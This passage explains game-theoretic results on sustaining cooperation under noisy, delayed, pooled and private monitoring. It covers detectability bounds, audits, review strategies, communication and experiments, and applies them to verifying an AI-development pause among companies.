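All three quantities are averages over the whole course of play, with later periods counting for less. The deviation gain is what a player would gain in the current period by departing from the plan. Detectability measures how much the departure changes the probabilities of the signals. For each signal, one takes the change in its probability as a fraction of its original probability, squares it, and then averages over the signals. If a player defects from mutual cooperation in the running example, the probability of a failure rises from 0.1 to 0.3 and the probability of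 no failure falls from 0.9 to 0.7. Detectability is therefore

0.1 × (0.2/0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.2/0.9)² = 0.40 + 0.04 ≈ 0.44.

Payoff variance is how much a player's own payoff varies over the course of play. It appears in the bound because a player has a reason to behave well only if good and bad signals lead to different futures. If the players cooperated in every period regardless of the signals, the variance would be zero, and so would the right-hand side of the bound. Unbroken mutual cooperation is therefore impossible with signals like these at any δ below 1.

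Deterring a deviation in any one period requires the player's future payoff to vary enough with the signal, and the harder the deviation is to detect, the more the payoff must vary. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove their limit by adding up the variation needed across all periods and showing that the total cannot exceed what the actual payoffs provide. If future payoffs depend heavily on what happens in one period, less variation is left to reward good behaviour in the others. Earlier results bounded incentives one period at a time and gave a limit proportional to 1/(1 − δ), while the new limit grows only with the square root of 1/(1 − δ).

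If the players cooperate most of the time, the bound requires them to spend at least 2.25 × (1 − δ)/δ of the game, counted with discounting, in mutual defection. That is 25% at δ = 0.9 and about 2.3% at δ = 0.99. Under the symmetric plan for the failure signal, they spend half the game in mutual defection at any δ, well above this minimum. The bound applies to every way of distributing the information, including one in which a neutral mediator sees all the signals and tells each player what to do. No arrangement can therefore do better than the bound, and real ones may do much worse.

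Delay tightens the bound. If the players use separate threads to handle a lag of K periods, each thread is a game with a discount factor of δ^(K+1), which replaces δ in the formula. At δ = 0.9, the factor δ/(1 − δ) is 9 without a lag and 1.1 with a lag of five periods. The required share of mutual defection is then almost 200%, which is impossible, although exact evidence could have sustained cooperation at that lag.

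The gap is wider for more patient players. At δ = 0.99, players with exact evidence can sustain cooperation at lags of up to 67 periods. With the failure signal, the bound rules out any lag above 35 periods for players who alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection in each thread. The symmetric plan needs δ^(K+1) to be at least 10/11, so it works only for lags of up to eight periods. These limits assume that the players judge each period separately. Pooling evidence from several periods can relax them.

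Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, players can do little more than follow their short-term interests. If it is much larger, they can achieve almost any payoffs that improve on the equilibria of the single game, provided each player has a separate public signal and no signal is extremely rare. Cooperation therefore depends on how patient players are relative to how fast information arrives. When AI agents act more often, detectability can shrink at the same rate as 1 − δ, so the ratio between them stays the same.

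### Larger groups

With more players, one noisy signal has to carry information about each of them. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) measure the information in a signal by its channel capacity, the most it can reduce uncertainty about what the players did in one period. They assume that each player's action sometimes goes wrong at random. Cooperation is then impossible if the channel capacity per player is much smaller than 1 − δ, where δ is the discount factor. A signal that is informative enough to support cooperation among five companies may therefore not be enough for five thousand software agents.

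Random audits can sustain cooperation as a group grows. Suppose an auditor checks a share η of the players each period and never makes a mistake. A player who fails an audit loses π in every later period, while everyone else goes on cooperating. A player gains nothing by cheating if δηπ ≥ (1 − δ)g. In the running example, with δ = 0.99, the auditor must check about 1% of players per period, or one player in a group of 100 and ten in a group of 1,000. In the general model, the audit rate that guarantees cooperation rises slightly with group size, in proportion to its logarithm.

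Collective punishment works far less well. Suppose each of ten players has an alarm that sounds with probability 0.1 if the player cooperates and 0.3 if the player defects, and all ten stop cooperating whenever any alarm sounds. At least one alarm then sounds in 65% of honest periods and in 73% of periods in which one player defects, a likelihood ratio of only 1.12. If the group instead stops cooperating only when all ten alarms sound in the same period, the ratio returns to 3 and the payoff to 1. But all ten sound in only one in ten billion honest periods, so the threat deters only players whose 1 − δ is below about one in ten billion.

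Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that this is a general problem. If all players' future payoffs must rise and fall together, the patience needed for cooperation grows almost exponentially with group size. They contrast such schemes with the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers. The Federation monitors each member's sales, searches the premises of rule-breakers and impounds their syrup, and can ultimately seize their farms. They found no evidence that individual producers follow the rules because they fear a price war.

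Rules that protect privacy can make individual punishment impossible. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, study signals that satisfy *differential privacy*, a standard from computer science that limits how much any one person's record in a database can affect what others see. In a repeated game, this means a change in one player's action multiplies the probability of any signal by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance γ.

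If one player's action barely affects the signal, it barely affects how the others behave later. With payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1, Pai and colleagues show that no equilibrium can ask a player to give up more than

**δ/(1 − δ) × (ε + γ)**

in any period. In the running example, payoffs run from 0 to 5, so the temptation g is 0.4 on this scale. At δ = 0.99, cooperation therefore needs ε + γ to be at least 0.004. Revealing the actions of a random sample of players satisfies the standard with ε equal to zero and γ equal to the share sampled. An auditor who checked fewer than 0.4% of players per period could not sustain cooperation with any punishment, which fits with the 1% that was enough above.

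Many signals become private in this sense without anyone intending it. If a group publishes totals with a fixed amount of random error, each member's effect on the totals shrinks as the group grows, so each member has less reason to cooperate. Pai and colleagues apply this to Green and Porter's model and find that a cartel with enough firms cannot collude, because a single firm hardly moves the price. Combining several weak signals helps because together they provide more information about each player than any one does, but processing a single signal further cannot recover information that the noise has removed.

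AI developers might ask an inspectorate to publish only the industry's total computing use, with enough noise added to hide each company's share. That noise would also hide a breach by any single company. But the result concerns only the action that the agreement restricts, so inspectors could keep a company's model designs and customer data secret without weakening deterrence, as long as they revealed whether it had kept to the pause.

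## Why pooled reports can work better than immediate ones

Delaying an accurate report can help players cooperate, and unlike adding noise, it doesn't permanently destroy information. In *Dynamic Games with Information Lag*, Bhaskar and Obara (2010) found that a lag often improves outcomes when monitoring is imperfect, but never when it is perfect. The lag helps because players can judge several periods together and so suffer from fewer false alarms.

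### One threat for several periods

In the running example, the failure signal has a probability of 0.1 under cooperation and 0.3 after a defection. If players see it every period, cooperation is worth only 1. Now suppose an inspectorate collects the signals and publishes them every four periods. The players cooperate throughout and consider punishment only if all four periods show a failure. They then hold the same lottery as before, switching to permanent mutual defection with probability α.

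If both players cooperate, all four periods fail with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. A single defection in any of the four raises this to 0.0003. The likelihood ratio is still 3, so under a threat just large enough to deter one defection, honest players lose, on average, half of what the defector would gain. But they now lose this amount once per report instead of once per period, because the same threat deters a defection in any of the four periods.

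Cheating more than once is even less attractive. A second defection adds 0.0006 to the probability of four failures, a third adds 0.0018 and a fourth adds 0.0054, but the gain from each is no larger than from the first.

For reports every T periods, with failure probabilities p after cooperation and q after a defection, the payoff satisfies

v = (1 − δ^T)π + δ^T(1 − αp^T)v,

and the threat deters a defection in the first period, which is the most tempting one, if

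(1 − δ)g ≤ δ^T × αp^(T−1)(q − p) × v.

Setting the two sides equal and eliminating α gives

**v = π − g/[(l − 1)(1 + δ + … + δ^(T−1))].**

For very patient players, the sum in brackets is close to T, so pooling divides the payoff lost to noise by about T. With four-period reports, the payoff approaches 2 − 1/4 = 1.75. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce showed that patient players can get as close as they like to full cooperation by lengthening the interval between reports.

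This works only if the players cannot see the signals before the report or infer them from their own payoffs. If they learned that the first period had gone well, which happens 90% of the time, they would know that the report could not trigger punishment and would defect for the next three periods.

### The best interval is finite

Four failures in a row are so rare that only a very patient player would fear the punishment. For each interval, the table shows the payoff that players approach as δ nears 1, and the lowest δ at which the threat works even if punishment is certain after a full run of failures.

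| Periods per report | Payoff approached | Minimum δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.986 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.9983 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.9998 |

At δ = 0.99, players who follow this rule can therefore use two-period reports but not three-period ones.

A less extreme rule makes longer intervals usable. Suppose reports come every 20 periods and the players consider punishment when a report shows five or more failures. Honest players reach that threshold in 4.3% of reports, and a single defection raises the figure to 5.9%. The likelihood ratio is only 1.37, but a false alarm can lead to punishment only once every 20 periods, and the arrangement is worth 1.70 at δ = 0.99. Reports every 30, 40 or 50 periods, with thresholds of six, seven and eight failures, are worth about the same.

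Lengthening the interval further eventually makes cooperation impossible under any rule, because a player could defect for the whole interval. At δ = 0.99, even exact evidence cannot deter a breach that lasts more than 68 periods. For any δ below 1, only finitely many interval lengths can sustain cooperation, so one of them must be best.

### When players can act more often

Shortening how long players are committed to an action can also destroy cooperation. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce found that when monitoring is imperfect and the interest rate is low, shorter commitments and faster reporting both make cooperation harder, while a lower interest rate always makes it easier. Shorter commitments reduce the gain from each defection, but also the evidence it leaves.

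How much damage this does depends on whether the signals indicate harm or success. Suppose failures occur at random, averaging one a year if both players cooperate and three a year if one defects. However short the period, a failure is about three times as likely if one player defects, so patient players can still get a payoff of about 1.

Now suppose the players see only successes, which come 12 times a year on average if both cooperate and four times a year if one defects. Only an absence of successes can suggest cheating. If the players choose their actions once a quarter, a quarter without successes has a probability of 5% under cooperation and 37% under defection, a likelihood ratio of 7.4, and cooperation is worth 1.69. If they choose once a month, the ratio for a month without successes is 1.95, just below the 2 required for symmetric punishment in the running example. If they choose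 daily, a day without successes is almost as likely under cooperation as under defection, and no amount of patience helps.

Pooling can restore some cooperation among fast players. Suppose they choose daily but learn of successes only once a quarter, and consider punishment only if there were none. Cooperation then yields a payoff of about 1 at low interest rates, less than the 1.69 they would get if they had to commit to an action for the whole quarter. The payoff is lower because a player can cheat for a single day, which barely changes the chance of a quarter with no successes. Half-yearly reports would raise the payoff to 1.5, but only at interest rates below about 1.5% a year, whereas quarterly reports work at rates up to about 18%.

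The same difference could matter for software agents that trade every second. An agent that infers cheating from complaints is less exposed to this problem than one that infers it from a lack of successful deliveries.

### Continuous noise and the lysine cartel

Some evidence arrives as a constantly fluctuating measurement rather than as sudden events. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, study two firms that see only a noisy market price, as in Green and Porter's model, but can change their output very often. They prove that collusion becomes impossible as the time between moves shrinks to zero, even if the firms can treat each other unequally or pay each other.

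False alarms do not become rare fast enough as the time between moves shrinks. If that time becomes 100 times shorter, the gain from cheating for one period falls about a hundredfold, and so does the extra risk of punishment needed to deter it. But cheating also shifts the average price by far less relative to the noise. A test just strong enough to deter it produces false alarms only about ten times less often per period, and because there are 100 times as many periods, false alarms become roughly ten times more frequent per year. In the limit, price wars wipe out the whole benefit of colluding.

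In one numerical example, the interest rate is 10% a year, and perfect collusion would raise each firm's profit by 12.5% over ordinary competition. If the firms can change their output 100 times a year, collusion raises profits by at most 1.5%. Very infrequent changes also make collusion harder, because a cheating firm profits for a long time before the others can react, so the best period length is somewhere in between.

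The firms could not solve this by agreeing to ignore daily prices and judge only the monthly average, because they would still see the daily prices. After a few high prices, a firm could safely overproduce for the rest of the month. After a few low ones, it would want to cut output to avoid a price war, but it would expect its rival to bear part of that cost. Knowing this, both firms would overproduce from the beginning.

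Sannikov and Skrzypacz compare their result with the history of the cartel in lysine, an amino acid. The members first tried and failed to maintain a target price. European executives blamed the American producer ADM, which was in fact overproducing, but the price alone could not prove it. The members then had their trade association collect each company's output figures every month. A company that had sold more than its share would have to buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly totals replaced a continuous price and also showed which company was responsible.

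*The Role of Information in Repeated Games With Frequent Actions* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2010) extends the distinction to other two-player games with frequent moves. Sudden events can support both mutual punishment and transfers from one player to another, while continuous noisy information can support only transfers. An industry-wide reading of electricity use that drifts up and down would therefore be a poor basis for threatening a joint return to racing, but a leaked document could be a better one.

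A mediator can get around the impossibility result. *The Power of Communication* (Rahman, 2014) shows that firms in the same kind of market can collude through secret monitoring and infrequent coordination, which a trade association could arrange. The association can keep the firms from learning too early which prices will count against them.

### When pooling adds little

Pooling helps a lot in these models because the players cannot punish a violator without hurting everyone. It helps much less when the signals show who the violator is, since patient players can then rely on transfers.

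In *Nonrecursive dynamic incentives*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025) compare a game in which everyone sees the signals with one in which only a mediator sees them and privately tells each player what to do. They assume that the signals can distinguish one player's deviations from another's. In games with a finite number of actions, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the loss from noise when the signals are public shrinks in proportion to √(1 − δ) as players become more patient. Hiding the signals can reduce this loss by at most a factor proportional to √(−ln(1 − δ)).

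That extra factor grows very slowly, from 2.1 at δ = 0.99 to 3.0 at δ = 0.9999, while the loss under public signals falls about tenfold. Pooling makes the evidence more precise, but it also requires larger rewards and punishments, which are harder to provide through transfers alone. The two effects almost cancel. This result holds as δ approaches 1, so hiding the signals may still be worthwhile at a given δ.

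For AI developers, evidence about which company broke a pause is a partial substitute for pooling reports. If an inspectorate can tell which company probably broke the pause, and the others can reduce that company's share of the benefits, the inspectorate has less reason to hold back its findings.

### Reviews of a single agent

Pooled evidence can also work when the person under review sees every interim result, as long as nobody else shares the work. *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting* (Radner, 1985) considers an employer who can see whether an employee's work succeeds in each period, but not how much effort the employee makes. The employer pays a fixed wage for R periods and then counts the successes. If the employee has met a quota, a new review period begins. Otherwise, both return for a while to the less efficient arrangement they would choose if they dealt with each other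 only once. Radner calls this a *review strategy*.

The quota is the number of successes expected from good effort over R periods, minus a margin for bad luck. Radner makes the margin grow faster than √R, so an honest employee becomes less and less likely to fail as R increases. The margin also grows more slowly than R, so the room for slacking becomes a smaller share of the total. Suppose good effort succeeds 90% of the time and the margin is R^0.6. Over 100 periods, the employer expects 90 successes and allows a shortfall of about 16, or 18%. Over 10,000 periods, the employer expects 9,000 successes and allows a shortfall of about 251, or 3%, but the margin has grown from about five standard deviations to more than eight.

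Radner proves that sufficiently patient parties can get as close as they like to the efficient outcome in this way. Employees may still coast once they have met the quota, or give up if they have fallen too far behind. He suggests sharing the proceeds of any extra successes with employees and lengthening the penalty for larger shortfalls.

Coasting does limited damage here because the employee must first earn the quota and has no partner who might make up the difference. In the market that Sannikov and Skrzypacz study, collusion collapses because each firm hopes its rival will take the necessary action. A government that reviews one developer's compliance is more like Radner's employer than like two developers watching the same industry-wide signal.

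### Lags that vary

An observation lag of fixed length can have the same benefit as a reporting interval. Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, describe a simple way to use it. With a lag of three periods, the players treat periods 1 to 4 as one block and periods 5 to 8 as another. The first block's game resumes in period 9, the second's in period 13, and so on. All the evidence about a block arrives after its last period ends and before its game resumes, so the players can judge the four periods together, as they would with a four-period report.

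Their main model has one long-lived player, a firm that chooses between high and low effort in each period and sells to a new customer each time. Customers learn the quality of earlier goods only after a lag, which may be random. The firm earns 1 per period if it works hard and customers trust it, and can gain an extra G by skimping. If l is again the likelihood ratio of a bad signal, the best payoff for a sufficiently patient firm is

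**v = 1 − G/[(l − 1)(1 + E)],**

where E is the expected number of periods, with later ones discounted, before the first quality signal of any kind arrives.

When G = 1 and l = 3, a very patient firm's payoff is 0.5 with no lag and 0.75 with a fixed lag of one period. If each good's quality instead becomes known either immediately or two periods late, with equal probability, the average lag is still one period, but the payoff falls to 0.71. Half the time, the first good's quality is known at once. Otherwise, there is an even chance that the second good's quality becomes known before the first's. The average wait for the first signal is therefore only 0.75 periods.

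If two lags have the same average length, the less variable one is at least as good for a patient firm. With a more variable lag, players get some evidence early, which makes it harder to keep them uninformed while they act.

### Choosing between three kinds of delay

An observation lag of three periods, a report every four periods, and a response lag of three periods can each let a cheat profit for four periods before punishment begins. If the evidence is exact, each raises the δ needed for steady cooperation from 0.5 to 0.84.

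With the noisy failure signal, very patient players can get close to 1.75 with four-period reports or a fixed three-period observation lag, but at most 1 with a three-period response lag if they treat each other alike. This is because players with a response lag still see every signal as it arrives. Players who could respond immediately would be free to wait three periods anyway, so forcing them to wait cannot give them a better equilibrium and only requires them to be more patient. Governments that want to restrain AI developers therefore have good reason to agree in advance on how they would respond to a breach, even if they choose to receive reports less often.

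How often the inspectorate should publish those reports depends on its evidence. If inspectors can establish exactly how each company used its chips, fortnightly reports are better than quarterly ones. If they have only an ambiguous industry-wide indicator, a longer interval could reduce the harm from false alarms, although it would also give a company that cheats more time to build a lead. The longer interval would also work only if the companies could not follow the indicator between reports. That may be difficult to ensure, because each company knows its own electricity use and may learn about its rivals' from leaks. It could then predict much of a quarterly report before publication.

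## When each player sees different evidence

The arrangements described so far rely on signals that every player sees, so a player who sees a bad signal can expect the others to act on it. Under private monitoring, players can't count on this because the others may have seen different signals.

### Retaliation after one misread signal

Suppose players A and B both use tit for tat with the running example's payoffs, and A mistakes B's cooperation in period 1 for defection. In period 2, A defects in retaliation and gets 5, while B cooperates and gets 0. B saw both players cooperate in period 1, so A's defection looks unprovoked, and B defects in period 3. A cooperates in period 3 because it saw B cooperate in period 2, so B's retaliation looks to A like a second offence.

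The two players take turns defecting until another misreading either restores cooperation or leads to mutual defection. If misreadings are independent and equally likely in both directions, the players eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the four outcomes. Each averages 2.25 per period, however rare the misreadings are.

Under grim trigger, a player who sees a bad signal would rather not punish. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each player misreads the other's move 1% of the time. Under grim trigger, B cooperates in period 1, so if A sees a defection in that period, it concludes that it misread the move. There is a 99% chance that B read A's move correctly and will cooperate again. A's expected total payoff is 14 if it punishes and 27 if it ignores the signal, which is not far below the 30 from unbroken cooperation.

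A will therefore ignore the signal. But if B knows this, B can defect in period 1 without being punished, so the plan fails. With a public signal, A would know that B had seen the same bad signal and was about to defect, so A would defect too.

### Making the other player's history irrelevant

One solution is to choose strategies so that a player does equally well whatever the other has seen. Michele Piccione, and separately Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, published equilibria of this kind in 2002. Here is a simple version for the example above, with δ at 0.9 and misreadings at 1%:

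- A player who is cooperating and sees a defection switches to defecting with probability 11.5%.
- A player who is defecting and sees cooperation switches back with probability 5.8%.

If B follows this plan and is cooperating, A gains 2 by defecting today, but this makes B more likely to switch to defecting, which lowers A's expected future payoffs by exactly 2. If B is defecting, A loses 1 by cooperating, but this makes B more likely to switch back, which raises A's expected future payoffs by exactly 1. A is therefore indifferent between its two actions whether or not B is cooperating, and doesn't need to guess what B saw. Following the same plan is as good for A as any alternative. If both players start by cooperating, each averages 2.98 per period, the same as the formula gives for a public signal of equal accuracy.

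The plan works only if the signals are fairly accurate. It fails if each player privately sees a version of the failure signal, which appears 10% of the time after cooperation and 30% of the time after defection. A player is then only about 1.3 times as likely to see no failure after the other cooperates as after the other defects, so a player who is defecting cannot reward the other's cooperation without rewarding defection almost as much.

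Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski extended the idea in 2006 to a folk theorem for games in general, provided the private signals are almost perfect. Their players divide the game into blocks of many periods. A player's first action in a block indicates whether it will treat the other well or badly until the block ends. At the start of each block, each player is indifferent to the other's private history. Sugaya (2011) later showed that the folk theorem holds for almost all private signals, including very noisy ones, even if the players never exchange messages, as long as each player has enough possible signals.

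### How exactly must players know each other's patience?

The switching probabilities above are right only for a δ of 0.9. If A's δ is 0.85, A can average 3.43 by always defecting, compared with 2.99 by following the plan. If A's δ is 0.95, A does slightly better by cooperating whatever it sees, so it never punishes and B can safely defect. B has to know exactly how patient A is to choose the right probabilities.

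*Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines which equilibria remain if players lack this knowledge. In a Blackwell equilibrium, the same strategies must remain optimal at every discount factor above some threshold. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome is defection in every round if the players' private signals are conditionally independent and every signal is possible after any actions. Conditional independence means that, given the actions, one player's signal reveals nothing about the other's.

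The proof starts from the problem with grim trigger. If A knows what B was supposed to do, A learns nothing from its signal about whether B now expects punishment or cooperation. The same response is therefore best for A after every signal, unless A is indifferent between two responses. Any cooperative equilibrium must involve such indifference. But if two actions give equal total payoffs over a range of discount factors, they must give equal payoffs in each period, including the current one. Cooperation and defection can't meet this condition in a prisoner's dilemma, because defection always gives a higher payoff in the current period.

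This argument works for any range of discount factors, however narrow, so the theorem doesn't depend on robustness at extreme levels of patience. Requiring a plan to be optimal across even a narrow range is still stricter than requiring it to be optimal under ordinary uncertainty. A company that is unsure when the AI race will end can choose a plan by averaging over the possibilities, and a rival that knew this average could, in principle, make it indifferent between its options. Blackwell equilibria rule that out because the plan must be optimal for each possibility separately. The requirement suits a company whose directors disagree about how much the future matters, since they would all have to support the same plan.

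The assumption that signals are conditionally independent is more restrictive. Cavounidis and colleagues call it "special and admittedly non-generic", and two companies that read the same leaked document would violate it. Even with such signals, Hitoshi Matsushima proved in 2004 that a folk theorem holds for the prisoner's dilemma when the discount factor is known. The negative result also depends on the game. In a version of hawk-dove, where the best reply to aggression is to back down, players with conditionally independent signals can act peacefully in every odd round for any δ of at least 18/23 (about 0.78).

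The result also does not cover shared evidence or players who can talk to each other. Cavounidis and colleagues prove folk theorems that hold without exact knowledge of δ under perfect monitoring, and under public monitoring if the signals distinguish one player's deviations from another's. They leave open whether small random changes in each player's payoffs could replace deliberate indifference when signals are private. The result is therefore best read as a warning about cooperation that relies on finely tuned private responses.

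### What messages add

A firm with unusually low sales may suspect a rival of cutting prices while other firms notice nothing. Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, show that firms can clear up this confusion by telling each other what they have seen, and prove folk theorems in which they do so voluntarily. The firms don't have to prove what they report, so they need a reason to be honest.

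With three or more players, the solution is to make each player's payoff independent of their own report. Obara (2005) explains in *Folk Theorem with Communication* that a transfer from player A to player B depends only on the remaining players' reports. Those players neither gain nor lose from the transfer, so they have no reason to lie. This could be hard to arrange among AI developers, because a company that reports a rival's breach may benefit when the others penalise that rival.

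With only two players, there is no such bystander. Each may also prefer to hide bad news, since reporting it could start a punishment that hurts the reporter too. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, identifies this problem and finds that two players can still get close to an efficient outcome in almost all cases. He also has players hold back their observations and reveal them together, which reduces the harm from false alarms in the same way as pooling public reports does.

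Holding back works best if the players' signals are independent. If they are correlated, a player who has seen several good signals can infer that the other has too, and that it can safely defect for the rest of the block. Obara avoids this problem by scoring each player's report against the others' reports. Under his conditions, the scores can be set so that a player who cooperates and reports honestly always has the same chance of a bad score, whatever it has seen. The player then can't learn from its own signals how the review is going. Defecting or lying raises its chance of a bad score. The method also works with two players.

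Sugaya's theorem shows that very patient players can cooperate without messages, so the value of communication is clearest when players are less patient. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, give a simple example in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each 0, and a player who defects alone gets 3. Each player privately sees one of two signals, which are equally likely whatever the players do. If both cooperate, the two signals nearly always match. Otherwise, they match only half the time.

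Without messages, neither player can learn anything about the other from its own signal, so both defect however patient they are. With messages, they report their signals after each period and defect permanently if the reports differ. Lying only makes a mismatch more likely, and a defector faces a 50% chance of a mismatch whatever it reports. If honest reports differ 1% of the time and the discount factor δ is 0.9, cooperation is worth 1.83 out of a possible 2. A mismatch therefore works like a public failure signal with a likelihood ratio of 50.

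Such a pattern could arise when two experts investigate the same question. If both do the work, they tend to reach the same answer, but an expert who has done nothing can only guess. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Awaya, 2021) applies the idea to sudden events that each player sees privately. In its numerical example, the players disagree ten times as often about whether an event happened after one of them defects. Without messages the players always defect, but with messages cooperation is worth 1.78 out of 2 on the scale of the running example.

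In a second example by Awaya and Krishna, the pattern is reversed, and no exchange of messages can sustain cooperation. The players' signals nearly always match when both defect and are unrelated otherwise. A player who defects against a cooperator can therefore report at random, and its reports look exactly like those of an honest cooperator.

Awaya and Krishna also derive a general limit on what players can achieve without messages. The limit depends on η, the most that one player's action can change the probabilities of the others' signals. In the running example at δ = 0.9, it rules out steady cooperation if η is below about two percentage points. Talking does not raise η, but it lets players use the correlation between their signals as extra evidence.

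### Evidence that arrives at unknown times, or never

The threads that handle a bounded lag work imperfectly when evidence can arrive arbitrarily late or never. Fudenberg and colleagues show that waiting can still make this problem small enough to manage.

Suppose evidence about a month's conduct has a 30% chance of arriving in that month, and the same chance in each later month until it arrives. A player who must respond the next month will lack the evidence 70% of the time. If the game is split into 13 threads, each resuming after 13 months, the player will lack it less than 1% of the time. The drawback is that players discount the future more heavily within each thread, where a monthly δ of 0.99 becomes 0.88.

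Fudenberg and colleagues then apply Hörner and Olszewski's method to two players who see almost-perfect signals and cannot talk, treating evidence that misses its deadline as if it had never arrived. A late signal about an earlier block gives a player no reason to change course, because the new block's strategies make the other player's past observations irrelevant. This gives a folk theorem if the chance that evidence never arrives is small enough. They do not know whether it extends to more than two players.

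Their second model allows any number of players and noisier evidence, but lets the players talk. In one example, coauthors each receive a copy of a journal's decision by post. The letters are identical but may arrive on different days or get lost, so the coauthors phone each other before deciding how to respond. At a fixed time, each player reports what the signal was or says they have not seen it. If the reports conflict, or if nobody has seen the signal, the players permanently stop cooperating in that thread.

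This harsh rule gives players a reason to report honestly. A player who has seen the signal expects others to have seen it too, so a false report would probably cause a conflict. A player who has seen nothing could invent a signal to avoid the case in which everybody's evidence is missing, but that would probably contradict someone else's report. For this reason, Fudenberg and colleagues require that a player who has seen nothing be almost certain that somebody else has seen the signal.

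Occasionally everyone's evidence will be late, and cooperation will end although nobody cheated. If this happens 0.1% of the time, players with a δ of 0.9 lose about 1% of the gain from cooperation, but players with a δ of 0.999 lose half of it, because they care more about the distant future, when cooperation has probably ended. Very patient players can avoid most of this loss by using more threads. With 105 threads, a δ of 0.999 becomes 0.9 within each one.

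The messages can also arrive late, as long as the maximum delay is known. Whether cooperation can be sustained if messages can take arbitrarily long is an open question.

### What a common record or a mediator can change

A shared, time-stamped record makes private evidence public. If A punishes B for a breach on the record, B knows why, and other players do not mistake the punishment for a new breach. The players also no longer need to know each other's patience (δ) exactly, because in the lottery based on the public failure signal, any punishment probability that deters defection at one δ also deters it at every higher δ. The time stamps provide the dates that threads require.

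A record can also combine weak signals. Suppose A and B each see a separate failure signal, again with a probability of 10% if both cooperate and 30% if one defects. Both signals show a failure in 1% of honest periods and in 9% of periods with a defection, so the likelihood ratio is 9 instead of 3. If the record captures both signals automatically, cooperation is worth 1.75, compared with 1 for a single signal, although δ must be at least 0.935. But if the players enter the signals themselves, each does better by leaving out a failure, because two reported failures could lead to a punishment that hurts them both. Automatic meters at data centres would therefore be more useful than a register that companies fill in, unless an inspector could check the entries.

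A record updated live would lose the benefit of pooled reports, but a neutral mediator could preserve that benefit by releasing evidence only on a schedule. *Perfect communication equilibria in repeated games with imperfect monitoring* proves a folk theorem for players who communicate through such a mediator. If the mediator relies on the players' reports, they still need a reason to be honest.

Neither a record nor a mediator makes the original measurements more accurate or available sooner, so noise and delay still limit cooperation.

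## Experiments with people and AI agents under noise and delay

Most repeated games have many equilibria, and only experiments can show which one players reach, if they reach one. Economists usually pay students to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma that a computer ends at random, so the chance of another round serves as the discount factor δ. More recently, researchers have run similar games with AI agents.

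### How people respond to a bad signal

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) recruited 384 people at Harvard. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round, and in the main conditions the computer had a 1/8 chance of reversing each chosen move. Players learned when the computer had reversed their own move, but not when it had reversed the other player's, so any defection by the other player might have been an accident.

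A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the other player gained between 3 and 8, depending on the condition. When the benefit was only 3, permanent defection was the only equilibrium under noise, although cooperation could have been sustained at the same δ without it. People still cooperated 32% of the time. In the three conditions where cooperation could be an equilibrium despite the noise, they cooperated 49% to 61% of the time.

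A low error rate did not visibly reduce cooperation. With a benefit of 8 points, people cooperated 78% of the time without errors, 82% with an error rate of 1/16 and 59% with an error rate of 1/8. They coped with errors by being slow to retaliate. In the noisy conditions that could support cooperation, they cooperated 63% to 77% of the time immediately after their partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many waited for two or three defections before punishing. This fits the theory, since grim trigger loses most of the gains from cooperation when accidents are common. Cooperative strategies also earned more than uncooperative ones in these noisy conditions, yet a substantial number of players seemed to defect throughout. According to FORRT's atlas of replications, a team led by Colin Camerer successfully replicated the study, *Slow to Anger and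 Fast to Forgive*, in 2016.

In that experiment both players saw the same moves. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) compared all three types of monitoring, with 206 people in New York, a δ of 0.9 and the same expected payoffs throughout. One group saw each other's moves exactly. A second group saw signals that were wrong 10% of the time, and both players saw both signals. In the third group, each player saw only the signal about the other's move. The first two rows of the table cover each group's last four games.

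| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing a bad signal | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and seeing a good signal | 22% | 47% | 35% |

Across all rounds, only the difference between perfect and public monitoring is statistically significant. Private monitoring therefore did much less harm than one might expect from the theory, in which cooperation under private signals depends on finely tuned random responses. After each game, players saw the full history of both players' moves and signals, which could have helped them by showing how others tended to behave.

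Noise also explains little of the shortfall from full cooperation. People who saw every move perfectly still cooperated less than half the time. With these payoffs, the switching strategies that make the other player's history irrelevant could have secured about 96% of the gains even under private monitoring.

About a fifth of the players with private signals appeared to keep a running score. They added a point for each good signal, subtracted one for each bad signal, and cooperated unless the score was negative. This score roughly pools the evidence, and players used it even though no reports were delayed. The 2019 version emphasises that strategies under noise were more complex and more lenient, which reduced the damage from false alarms.

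### Too little punishment when evidence is poor

A less accurate signal should provoke a stronger reaction, because a player's behaviour has less effect on what the other player sees. *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama, 2019) tested this with 224 people in Tokyo. Each game had a 29/30 chance of continuing after every round. Private signals were right 90% of the time for half of the players and 70% of the time for the other half.

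| | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in all rounds | 84.5% | 59.8% |
| Cooperation after a good signal | 92.4% | 72.6% |
| Cooperation after a bad signal | 56.0% | 43.7% |
| Observed drop after a bad signal, in percentage points | 36.5 | 28.9 |
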